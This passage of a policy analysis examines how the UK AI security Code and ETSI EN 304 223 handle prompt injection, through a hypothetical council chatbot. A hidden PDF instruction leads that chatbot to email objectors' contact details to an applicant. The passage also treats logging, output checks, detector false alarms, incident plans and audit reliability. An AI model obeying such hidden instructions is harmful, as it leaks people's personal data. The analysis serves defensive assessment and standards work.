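ETSI's guide is inconsistent about how much of this to keep. Its general advice for 12.1 includes logging data flows and model outputs, but its chatbot example limits logging to metadata such as timestamps, session IDs and response times. The example advises against logging full prompts or responses unless the operator anonymises them or explicitly needs them for troubleshooting. Sotiropoulos's guide has the same example. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, tool use and API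 calls.

Both pieces of advice contain qualifications, so an operator could cite official support for either kind of log. David C's advice is more recent and specific to prompt injection. It seems better for a system that reads strangers' documents and can act on them, while metadata may be enough for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours.

### The planning attack in two logs

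Suppose the attack happens before the council has added any controls, and 14 people have objected to the application. The two logs below are hypothetical.

| Time | Sufficient log | Minimal log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Officer LT332 chooses "Summarise" for the application | Officer LT332 starts a session |
| 10:02:12 | The software retrieves a PDF that the applicant uploaded on 12 November | No entry |
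| 10:02:13 | The exact prompt, including the white text | A request goes to the model |
| 10:02:15 | The model outputs a query for objectors' contact details, and the database returns 14 records | The chatbot's account queries the database |
| 10:02:18 | The model outputs an email to the applicant containing the 14 records, and the mail server accepts it | The chatbot's account sends an email |
| 10:02:24 | The full summary that the officer sees | The session ends after 13 seconds |

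Two weeks later, an objector complains that the applicant has their telephone number. The council can tell from the minimal log that the chatbot sent an email during LT332's session, but not whether the officer asked for the email, what it contained or which document caused it. The council may suspect the officer, and it has no way to find other applications that contain the same hidden line.

With the sufficient log, an investigator can trace the email back through the 14 records, the query and the prompt to the applicant's PDF. They can then search other prompts for the same sentence.

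The order of events doesn't quite prove that the PDF caused the email, because the prompt contained other text. The investigator could run the saved prompt 20 times on a test copy with the hidden line and 20 times without it. If the model tried to send the email in 15 of the first set and none of the second, there would be little doubt that the hidden line caused it. The test needs the same version of the model, so the council should run it before the model company withdraws that version.

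The minimal log arguably satisfies the literal wording of 12.1, since every entry records an action. An assessor could still object that it doesn't "support" an incident investigation. The easiest way to check is to plant a harmless instruction in a test copy, give the log to someone who doesn't know what happened, and ask them which document was responsible and what data left the system.

A log of tool calls is not enough to investigate every attack. In EchoLeak, the data would have left when the employee's browser loaded an image, so a log of Copilot's tool calls might have contained nothing suspicious. Investigators would have needed the model's full output, which included the image's address, or the browser's network records. A log also has to match what the live system did, and xAI's public history of Grok's prompts did not.

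### Personal data in the logs

The sufficient log contains 14 people's contact details. Over a year it would become a second copy of much of the case database, and anyone who broke into it could take far more than the applicant did. Data protection law also requires the council to keep no more personal data than it needs. These are good reasons for ETSI's caution about logging full prompts. ETSI recommends encrypting chat metadata, restricting access to it and keeping it for one year.

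The council can store much less personal data and still keep most of the evidence:

- It can log a document's ID and hash instead of a second copy, provided the case database keeps the original file unchanged.
- It can replace contact details with record numbers. Investigators can then look up the 14 people without the log containing their telephone numbers.
- It can keep full prompts and outputs for a shorter time, such as 90 days, in separate storage that staff open only for a named incident.
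- It can suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a possible attack.

Anonymising the full text is less reliable, because software that removes names and addresses may miss some and may also remove part of the injected instruction.

With any time limit on keeping the full text, the council may delete evidence of an attack before anyone discovers it. In one of ETSI's scenarios, the authorities notify an organisation that someone has used its chatbot for misinformation for the past six months. The council could keep the full text for longer when its chatbot has used a tool that can change records or send data out.

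It also shouldn't rely on the model provider's records. In another of ETSI's examples, a chatbot developer chooses a model provider partly because the provider limits its logging of customer data. This is good for privacy, but it means only the developer has a full record.

Under 10.1 (5.3.1-1), the council shall tell End-users how it will use, access and store their data, including any logs of their conversations. Objectors are not End-users, so any duty to tell them would come from data protection law.

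### Checking outputs before they take effect

Even a perfect log records an email only as the system sends it, which is too late to stop it. None of the 72 provisions requires an organisation to check a model's output before software acts on it.

Provision 4.1 of the May 2024 draft did contain such a requirement. Developers and System Operators had to provide "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes". Software that blocks emails containing objectors' details would have been a clear example. The UK Government rewrote the provision as the current recommendation on human oversight. It explained that some respondents had misinterpreted the principle and others were concerned about the burden.

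The government also added provisions 9.4 (5.2.5-4) and 9.4.1 (5.2.5-4.1) because some respondents wanted requirements on evaluating model outputs. But both are recommendations for Developers under the principle on testing, and neither requires a check on each live output.

This seems a real loss for anyone concerned with prompt injection. "Effective" would have been about as hard to audit as "withstand" in 2.2 (5.1.2-2), but an assessor could at least have asked what safeguards there were between the model and the mail server. David C later gave designers much the same advice. An assessor who wants to require such safeguards now has to rely on 2.2.

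The simplest way for organisations to check outputs is to apply rules on destinations and types of data. For example, before the mail server receives a message, ordinary software checks that the recipient is on the case file and that the text contains no telephone number from an objector's record. This would stop the planning attack however the applicant worded the instruction. It would not detect a summary that leaves out objections, because the summary contains nothing the rules forbid.

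A second model can review actions that are hard to describe in rules. It receives the officer's task and the proposed tool call, and checks whether the call fits the task. The software should not show it the PDF, because the hidden text could influence the reviewer too. The attacker's words may still reach it through the tool call. Anthropic's Auto Mode also checks actions automatically, with the mixed results described earlier.

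Anomaly detection compares the system's behaviour with its normal pattern. Suppose the chatbot has prepared 4,000 summaries without once trying to send an email. If the summaries are independent, the true rate of such attempts is below about 0.075%, at 95% confidence. A single attempt is worth investigating even if nobody wrote a rule against it. The method is weaker when normal work varies a lot. An email to an applicant looks ordinary if the officer has asked for a reply. A new function will also cause false alarms until the software has enough examples of its normal use.

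The timing of the check matters as much as the method. In the log above, three seconds pass between the database query and the email. An alert to the security team would come too late to stop that email, though it could prevent a second one. If nobody can undo an action, the software has to hold it until the check is complete.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a supplier runs planning chatbots for 50 councils. Together the chatbots read 100,000 documents a month, of which 20 are malicious. The supplier's detector catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It performs much better than the detectors measured in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

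- Malicious documents flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Harmless documents flagged: 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The supplier gets about 1,019 alarms a month, of which 19 are real (roughly one in 54), and one malicious document still gets through. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, staff spend about 85 hours a month on them.

The table shows how this changes with a different detector, or with a second check on everything the first one flags.

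| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 1% of harmless documents | 19.0 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Catches 99%, flags 1% | 19.8 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Catches 95%, flags 0.1% | 19.0 | 100 | 16% |
| First detector, then a second that catches 90% and flags 2% | 17.1 | 20 | 46% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while catching more attacks hardly changes it. The second check in the last row misses almost two more attacks, which makes that row less attractive than it looks. Its figures also depend on the two detectors making mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both are language models with similar training.

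When the detector flags a document, the software could remove the chatbot's access to email and contact details for that session, so the supplier wouldn't have to send every alarm to a person. A false alarm would then slightly inconvenience an officer instead of taking five minutes of the security team's time. Staff could concentrate on sessions in which the chatbot tried to use a tool it no longer had. There would be far fewer of these, and a much larger share would probably be real attacks.

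### Analysing logs and watching for change

ETSI's examples of log analysis for a chatbot are designed to detect poor performance. For provision 12.1, ETSI suggests looking for repeated failed responses in session logs, and for 12.2, it suggests an alert when failed user queries exceed a threshold. In the planning attack, every step succeeded and the officer received a normal summary, so neither check would have detected the attack. ETSI also suggests alerts for unauthorised access to protected data, but the chatbot's access was authorised.

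David C's suggestion is more useful. Attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool and API calls can reveal an attack at an early stage. Failed calls become a better signal as the council removes permissions. If the chatbot has no access to email while it prepares a summary, an injected instruction to send an email produces a failed call, which rarely has an innocent explanation.

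ETSI's guide recommends analysing logs "regularly", which Sotiropoulos defines as ranging from continuous, daily or weekly for high risks to quarterly or annual for lower ones. The council rated the planning attack High for both likelihood and severity, so an annual review would be hard to defend. If the council uses a language model to read the logs, that model should have no access to tools, because the full prompts in the logs contain the same hostile text that misled the chatbot.

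The internal states in 12.3 are the numbers that a model calculates between receiving a prompt and producing an output. ETSI's chatbot example includes no action on them, on the grounds that another company operates the model and the existing logging is sufficient. The first reason is sound, since a council that uses a commercial model through an API normally can't see its internal states. The second is weak because the same guide advises against logging full prompts. The company operating the model can monitor internal states, as the researchers' own detector in *When Benchmarks Lie* does.

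ETSI also misquotes 12.3 in its guide, writing that organisations should monitor internal states where "they feel" it could help. That phrase comes from the May 2024 draft and does not appear in DSIT's final Code, the April 2025 specification or ETSI's European Standard. A model company that followed the guide's version could say it didn't feel monitoring would help, but under the actual text it would have to defend that view.

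For 12.4, ETSI's chatbot example again takes no action, because the organisation doesn't use prompts to train the model. This overlooks that behaviour can also change when the model company updates the model, or when the council edits the system prompt or starts accepting a new type of document. The council could run the same 300 hostile documents through a test copy each month. If the number that succeeded rose from three to 12, the change would probably not be due to chance, and the council should look for the cause even if officers had noticed nothing.

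### Incident plans and recovery

The draft Code required only an incident management plan. Provision 6.5 of the final Code also requires a recovery plan, and organisations must test and maintain both. Provision 5.3 (5.2.1-3) requires System Operators to tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems.

ETSI's example incident plan for a chatbot covers hostile inputs that cause inappropriate responses. Under the plan, the organisation isolates the malicious queries and updates its input validation. The planning attack involves no malicious query, because the officer's request was innocent. If the council isolated only that request, the PDF would stay on file and the next officer to ask for a summary could trigger the attack again. ETSI also suggests switching to a backup model if the main one becomes unreliable, but the backup would read the same PDF.

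A plan for indirect injection could run in this order:

1. Switch off the tool that the attack used.
2. Preserve the logs before any automatic deletion.
3. Quarantine the document, and remove its text from any search index that the chatbot uses.
4. Find every session in which the chatbot read the document, and every other document with similar text.
5. List the people affected and the data that left.
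6. Test the repaired system with the original document before switching the tool back on.

The fifth step is urgent because UK data protection law generally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach that puts people at risk. With the minimal log, the council might spend that time working out whose details it had lost. A discussion exercise could miss this problem because participants tend to assume the records exist, so an assessor should ask for a test that uses real logs from a simulated attack.

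The draft required restoring a known good state, but DSIT reduced this to a recommendation after feedback. The change matters less for prompt injection because the planning attack doesn't alter the model, the system prompt or the settings, so restoring earlier copies of them would leave the same weakness. Restoring the whole case database to a date before the upload would remove the PDF, but also every genuine application and objection received since.

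Restoration is more useful when an injected instruction has changed something, such as a case record. ETSI recommends backing up the chatbot's configuration and the data it retrieves, including the search index. The council would also need a log of each change the chatbot made, so that it could reverse those changes without undoing officers' own work.

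## Deciding whether the provisions have been met

After an attack, the council may have to show that it followed the Code. A customer may ask a supplier to show the same before signing a contract. In both cases, someone has to decide whether each provision has been met. When ETSI published the specification in April 2025, it called the 72 provisions "trackable". An organisation can track them in a spreadsheet, with a name and a date beside each one, but deciding what would justify marking one as met is harder.

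### What makes a requirement auditable

An assessor can audit a requirement reliably if it has:

- a named party that must meet it;
- something to observe, such as a document, a setting or the system's behaviour in a test;
- a criterion that separates a pass from a fail;
- stated evidence, so that the organisation knows what to keep and the assessor knows what to ask for;
- agreement in practice, meaning that two competent assessors who see the same evidence reach the same verdict.

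Provision 6.5 (5.2.2-5) does well on most of these. It names Developers and System Operators, and an assessor can ask for an incident plan, a recovery plan and the record of a test. Provision 2.2 (5.1.2-2) names the same parties but has no criterion for passing. The most common gap is the lack of stated evidence. The provisions hardly ever specify what would show that an organisation has met a duty, unless the duty is itself to write something down.

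The table covers the 22 provisions most relevant to the planning attack, plus 2.7 (5.1.2-7) and 3.3 (5.1.3-3), which concern suppliers. An assessor can mostly check a "records" provision from documents and logs. A "judgement" provision requires the assessor to judge whether something is adequate, and an "outcome" provision requires a result. "Yes" means two assessors would probably agree, from the text alone, on whether the provision has been met.

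| Provision | Type | Auditable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1 (5.1.3-1.1) | Records | Yes | Change dates either match threat-model reviews or don't |
| 6.5 (5.2.2-5) | Records | Yes | Two plans and a dated test |
| 8.3 (5.2.4-3) | Records | Yes | The log either contains the live system prompt or doesn't |
| 9.1 (5.2.5-1) | Records | Yes | Any security test report will do |
| 9.2 (5.2.5-2) | Records | Yes | Any test before deployment will do |
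| 10.2.1 (5.3.1-2.1) | Records | Yes | Users either have guidance on failures or don't |
| 2.3 (5.1.2-3) | Records | Partly | Unclear whether the trail must show each edit and editor |
| 3.2 (5.1.3-2) | Records | Partly | Unclear whether publishing a warning is enough |
| 7.3 (5.2.3-3) | Records | Partly | The ETSI guide accepts other people's evaluations |
| 11.2 (5.4.1-2) | Records | Partly | No definition of a "major" update |
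| 12.1 (5.4.2-1) | Records | Partly | No definition of an "action" |
| 12.2 (5.4.2-2) | Records | Partly | Reviews leave notes, but there is no set frequency |
| 2.6 (5.1.2-6) | Judgement | Partly | Permissions are visible, but the organisation defines "functionality" |
| 2.7 (5.1.2-7) | Judgement | Partly | Due diligence leaves a file with no required contents |
| 3.1 (5.1.3-1) | Judgement | Partly | The analysis exists or doesn't, but its coverage is open to dispute |
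| 3.1.3 (5.1.3-1.3) | Judgement | Partly | Controls can match a risk tolerance that is far too high |
| 4.1 (5.1.4-1) | Judgement | Partly | Even an off switch might count as oversight |
| 9.2.1 (5.2.5-2.1) | Judgement | Partly | No definition of "independent" |
| 3.3 (5.1.3-3) | Judgement | No | "Assurance" could mean a letter or a month of tests |
| 3.4 (5.1.3-4) | Judgement | No | The organisation's own risk appetite sets the standard |
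| 5.4.1 (5.2.1-4.1) | Judgement | No | Assessors can disagree on whether it covers live inputs |
| 4.3 (5.1.4-3) | Outcome | Partly | The approval gate is testable, but the required reduction in risk is unstated |
| 9.4.1 (5.2.5-4.1) | Outcome | Partly | An evaluation leaves a report, but "unintended influence" has no measure |
| 2.2 (5.1.2-2) | Outcome | No | No limit on successful attacks and no description of the attacker |

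All six provisions marked "Yes" are about records. Some are easy to audit only because they require little. An assessor can settle 9.1 in minutes, but assessing 2.2 could take weeks and still end in disagreement.

### The missing conformance specification

Neither official guide explains how to verify conformity. Sotiropoulos leaves the subject out because standards bodies have a separate process for writing conformity assessment specifications, and sees a key role for the assurance and certification industry. ETSI's own guide also excludes conformity assessment. Sotiropoulos's guide can still inform a test plan.

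TS 104 216 is the conformance assessment specification for the European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard refers to it as if it already existed, as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. But in January 2026, a month after ETSI adopted the standard, an announcement on Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development.

ETSI doesn't seem to have published the conformance specification yet. In July 2026 the web page of its AI security committee (*TC SAI*) showed documents on computing platforms, incident reporting and generative AI but none on conformance. The page lists only some of the committee's work, so this is weak evidence. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025), by the committee's chair, listed six active or proposed work items in May 2025. None was a conformance specification, so the project is probably fairly new.

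ETSI's usual test specifications give some idea of what a test specification for the provisions might contain. In the format that ETSI's *Conformance Testing* describes, each test has a stated purpose and a detailed test case, written in a language that software can run. This works well for communication protocols, where a tester sends a message and the device either gives the correct reply or doesn't. With prompt injection, however, the same hostile PDF can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. A specification for provision 2.2 would therefore have to state how many attempts to make, who should design them and how many successful attacks would mean that a system fails the test.

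For some harms, the tester can run a simpler test by assuming that the model has obeyed the attacker, sending the resulting tool call directly, and checking whether the rest of the software blocks it. This test gives nearly the same result every time.

Publication alone would not make the tests compulsory. TS 104 216 is an informative reference in the European Standard, so an organisation could conform to the standard without passing the tests. A customer who wants to require the tests would need to cite both documents in the contract.

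### A general method for continuous audits

In the meantime, an assessor could use the method in TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) announced in January. It is designed for assessing AI systems continuously, since an audit at a single point in time misses later changes. It covers quality, safety, security, transparency and governance, and is not specific to EN 304 223.

Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes a way to audit such systems. An organisation gathers the requirements that apply to its system, links them to risks, and turns them into metrics with thresholds that software can check. Each assessment starts on a schedule or after an event such as a model update. The organisation can review the results itself or give an external auditor access to the reports and evidence.

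For the planning chatbot, the steps might look like this:

1. The requirement is 2.2, and the risk is that a hostile document makes the chatbot disclose objectors' contact details.
2. The metric is the number of test documents, out of 300, that cause the test mail server to receive those details.
3. The threshold is zero.
4. The test runs monthly, and whenever the council changes the model, the system prompt or the tools.
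5. The mail server's log is the evidence, and any delivery of contact details counts as a failure.

This would be much better than an annual questionnaire. But the organisation sets its own threshold, and another council could choose 15 out of 300 and report that it conforms. An external auditor could object, though neither the Code nor the European Standard would settle the argument. The automated tests would also cover only known attacks.

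### The report on generative AI, and work on agents

When ETSI (2026) announced the European Standard, it said that a forthcoming report, TR 104 159, would apply the principles to generative AI and provide "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), which came out the same month, contains no tests of prompt injection.

It does describe indirect prompt injection better than ETSI's earlier guide does. The description covers instructions hidden in data that the system accesses, such as incoming emails or saved documents. An assessor can cite this against a supplier that has tested only typed prompts. The advice on mitigation is a single sentence that recommends good data hygiene, evaluation before deployment, user training and technical guardrails, without setting a measure for any of them. The document is also a technical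 report, and ETSI technical reports do not use "shall" for requirements of their own.

Its section on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, is more useful for audits. ETSI warns that results are hard to compare because testers tailor their attacks to each model, and that controlled tests don't fully reproduce real use. A council therefore can't rank two suppliers by the number of successful attacks each reports. To compare them, it would have to give the same testers the same amount of time with each product.

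According to the report, its threats and mitigations also apply to agents. ETSI does not appear to have a separate specification for agents, although ETSI (2026) scheduled an October talk by Cadzow on EN 304 223 as a baseline for agentic AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has started work on *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*, which is due in December 2027. The ITU will consult ETSI's committee, among other groups.

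### Certification and the EU AI Act

No certification scheme based on the Code or EN 304 223 seems to exist yet. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses the obstacles to a market in independent AI assurance and ways for the government to support its quality, which suggests that the market still needed developing. Individual customers may already require the standard in unpublished contracts.

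A private firm can offer an audit against the standard, but it would have to write its own pass criteria. A buyer who receives a certificate should ask for those criteria and the test results.

Following the European Standard doesn't give a company a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act either. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal, can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Cadzow told a workshop in May 2025 that nobody had invited ETSI to work on the request, though he considered ETSI's work still relevant to the act. The Estonian edition of ETSI's standard lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

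### How consumer devices got a testable standard

The UK took this route earlier with internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. It published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for them in October 2018. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, then published a test specification, TS 103 701, in August 2021. Since April 2024, UK law has required manufacturers to meet a small part of the standard.

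TS 103 701 works in two stages. The manufacturer first states which provisions its device meets and describes how. A laboratory then checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision, and whether the device matches the description. To check the provision against universal default passwords, for example, the laboratory can read how the manufacturer generates passwords and then examine devices.

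| Criterion | No universal default passwords | Provision 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | In practice, the manufacturer | Developers and System Operators |
| What to observe | The passwords on the devices | The system's behaviour under attack |
| Pass criterion | Each password is unique to the device, or the user sets it | The system "withstands" attacks |
| Evidence | The method of generating passwords, and sample devices | Not stated |
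| Agreement | Very likely | Unlikely if any attack succeeds |

The comparison holds 2.2 to a somewhat unfair standard. A shared default password is one specific mistake that a manufacturer can eliminate, but no equally short rule would solve prompt injection, because nobody can eliminate it from a current language model.

The provisions that became UK law are among the easiest to check. They ban universal default and easily guessable passwords, and require manufacturers to publish how to report security problems and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The 2018 guideline on validating input data, which is the closest to prompt injection, did not become law. If parts of the AI Code became law in the same way, they would most likely be duties such as publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy under 6.4 (5.2.2-4), and 2.2 would probably stay voluntary.

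ETSI published its test specification for devices 14 months after the European Standard. The same interval for AI would end in February 2027, so ETSI isn't late by that precedent.

### Relying on a supplier's evidence

A council can inspect its own settings, but it can't inspect the model company's training or internal tests. Several provisions deal with this:

- Under 2.4 (5.1.2-4), an organisation that uses an external component shall carry out an AI security risk assessment and due diligence.
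- Under 2.7, an organisation that works with an external provider shall carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider adheres to the Code or, in ETSI's version, the standard.
- Under 3.3, where an outside party is responsible for AI security risks in an organisation's infrastructure, the System Operator should obtain assurance that the party can address them.

The compulsory part of 2.7 requires an investigation but no action on the result. A council could discover that a supplier had never tested for indirect injection, record the fact and sign the contract. Whether the council had done enough about the risk would then depend on 2.2 and 3.1.3.

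Most buyers can't follow the recommendation to "ensure" adherence. A council can't make a large model company follow a standard, and without a certification scheme it will often have only the company's word that it does. The supplier between them has the same problem. It may base its own claim of conformity partly on the model company's claim, when nobody in the chain has tested the system with a document that contains a hidden instruction.

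If "address" in provision 3.3 means "eliminate", no supplier can honestly give assurance about prompt injection. A supplier can reasonably claim to address the risk if it limits the damage, tests its controls and tells customers what risk remains.

A council could ask a chatbot supplier for:

- the threat-model entry for indirect injection;
- a test report that identifies the exact model, tools and settings, and states whether the testers adapted their attacks;
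- the attacks that worked, and what the supplier changed afterwards;
- a list of the controls that the council has to configure itself;
- notice before any change of model or tools, with time to test it.

The test report can't cover anything the council adds later, such as a connection to email.

Small buyers could share the cost of better evidence. If an independent test of a product cost £20,000 and 50 councils split the bill equally, each would pay £400 and then only have to test its own connections and settings. Alternatively, the supplier could pay for the test and recover the money through its price. In either case, the councils should choose the testers and receive the full report.

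### The planning chatbot under two assessors

Suppose two assessors audit the same hypothetical chatbot. Both are competent, and they receive the same file:

- The threat model rates indirect injection High. Officers see a notice about the risk, and the council keeps every version of the system prompt.
- Case queries leave out contact details, and an officer approves every email to an outside address. The council has tested the approval software but not the officers.
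- Software removes hidden text from new uploads. It doesn't check letters already in the case database.
- Before launch, outside testers failed to extract contact details. They did write a letter that made the chatbot omit other people's objections in 12 of 20 runs. The council relies on officers reading the originals.
- The council has since moved to a newer version of the model on the strength of the company's system card. It has also added a tool that books site visits. It did not test the chatbot again or review the threat model.
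- Logs record every tool call but not the text of prompts. Staff review them monthly.
- Incident and recovery plans exist, but nobody has rehearsed them.
- The model company has signed a statement that it follows EN 304 223.

The assessors agree on 16 of the 24 provisions. They pass 14 and fail two: 3.1.1, because the council added a tool without reviewing the threats, and 6.5, because it never tested its plans. They disagree on the other eight:

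| Provision | Lenient assessor | Strict assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Pass: the contact details stayed inside the council | Fail: one letter can suppress objections, and the tests predate the new model |
| 2.7 | Pass: the council obtained a signed statement | Fail: collecting a signature is not due diligence |
| 3.3 | Followed: the statement gives assurance | Not followed: it contains nothing about prompt injection |
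| 4.3 | Pass: the approval software works | Fail: nobody knows whether officers notice bad requests |
| 5.4.1 | Pass: the duty applies to design, and the council checks uploads anyway | Fail: old letters reach the model without a check |
| 7.3 | Pass: the ETSI guide allows external evaluations | Fail: reading a system card is not re-running an evaluation |
| 11.2 | Followed: the changes were routine | Not followed: a new model and a new tool are major changes |
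| 12.1 | Pass: the log contains every action | Fail: an investigator could not find the document behind an attack |

Agreement on 16 out of 24 may sound tolerable, but two assessors who pass most things will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The lenient assessor passes 22 of the 24 provisions and the strict one passes 14, counting a recommendation as passed if the council followed it. So pₑ = (22/24 × 14/24) + (2/24 × 10/24) ≈ 0.57, and κ ≈ (0.67 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.23. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

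The figure comes from one invented case, so it only illustrates the method. Before it publishes TS 104 216, ETSI could measure the real value by giving several assessors the same file, then rewrite the tests on which they disagree.

The council could review the new tool and rehearse its plans in about a week, which would correct the two failures that both assessors found. The lenient assessor would then find that the council met every requirement, even though the letter that suppresses objections would still work. The strict assessor would still count six failures and two recommendations not followed.

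The strict verdicts seem better on most of the eight, particularly 4.3, 7.3 and 12.1, where the lenient readings defeat the provision's purpose. But on 5.4.1, the words "when designing the model" give the lenient assessor a real argument. The council should agree readings of the disputed terms with its assessor before the audit starts, and the assessor should state them in the report so that readers can tell what "conforms" means.

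### Whether broad wording is a fault

One argument for broad wording is that techniques change faster than standards. A standard drafted in 2024 might have required markers around untrusted text, a defence that adaptive attackers have since defeated. Correcting it would have taken another round of drafting and a vote by national bodies. An assessor can still apply "withstand", even to attacks that nobody knew about when ETSI adopted the standard.

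According to NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the agency also wanted requirements that the AI industry would accept as reasonable and proportionate, and respondents to the consultation mainly asked for more guidance.

The argument against broad wording is that a supplier can claim conformity for a vulnerable system, and a buyer who sees only the claim will probably choose the cheaper product. Broad wording also leaves the assessor to decide whether a provision has been met, so a supplier has a reason to look for a lenient assessor.

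The case for broad wording depends on guides and tests supplying the detail. So far the guides are optional, TR 104 159 adds almost nothing on prompt injection, and the test specification has apparently not been published. Until it is, the objection to broad wording seems stronger.

A provision can be testable without specifying a technique. The rule on device passwords lets manufacturers generate passwords however they like, and it has needed little change since 2018. Provision 2.2 could remain as a general duty covering unforeseen attacks, alongside narrower provisions for properties that an assessor can test.

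### Three tighter provisions and their costs

The following drafts are illustrations, and no standards body has proposed them. The first would supplement 2.2:

> Where an AI system reads content that an outsider could have written or altered, the System Operator shall list every way the system can disclose data, change a record or make a payment. A control outside the model shall block each of these actions unless a user or a fixed rule has authorised it. The System Operator shall test each control assuming that the model has followed an attacker's instruction.

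An assessor could compare the list with the permissions on the mail server and database, then send an unauthorised email request on a test copy to check whether the software blocks it.

The main drawback is inconvenience. Approving 1,000 emails a month at one minute each would take officers about 17 hours. Agents that handle unpredictable requests would also complete fewer tasks. The draft would miss any route that the operator failed to list, as Microsoft might have failed to list the image route in EchoLeak, and it does not address distorted summaries.

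The second draft would replace 9.2 for systems that read outsiders' content:

> Before deployment and at least once a year, testers who know the system's defences shall attack it through every source of outside content. The System Operator shall set the highest acceptable attack success rate for each harm before the test, and shall switch off the affected function if the result exceeds it. After any change to the model, system prompt or tools, the System Operator shall repeat a fixed set of attacks.

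Both assessors would fail the council under this draft, because the council changed the model and added a tool without repeating any attacks. They could also give the distorted summaries a clear pass or fail, since the council would have had to decide in advance whether 12 successes in 20 runs was acceptable.

Two testers for ten days, at an assumed £1,000 a day each, would cost £20,000 a year. That may be reasonable for a council that handles personal data, but a small shop would probably give up its chatbot. The provision could exempt systems that hold no sensitive data and cannot take actions. Operators could still set a generous limit, so customers should have a right to see it.

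The third draft would make 12.1 more specific:

> For each reply and tool call, System Operators shall keep records that allow an investigator to identify the content in the model's prompt, the source of that content, and any data the system sent or changed. They shall keep these records for at least 90 days.

An assessor could check this with the planted instruction suggested for 12.1. The council's current log would fail because it doesn't record which text the model read.

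Storage would cost very little. If the chatbot reads 2,000 documents a month and each contains 50 kilobytes of text, three months of text comes to about 300 megabytes. Protecting the personal data in that text would cost more. A small operator might reasonably decide that a chatbot with no access to personal files would be cheaper.
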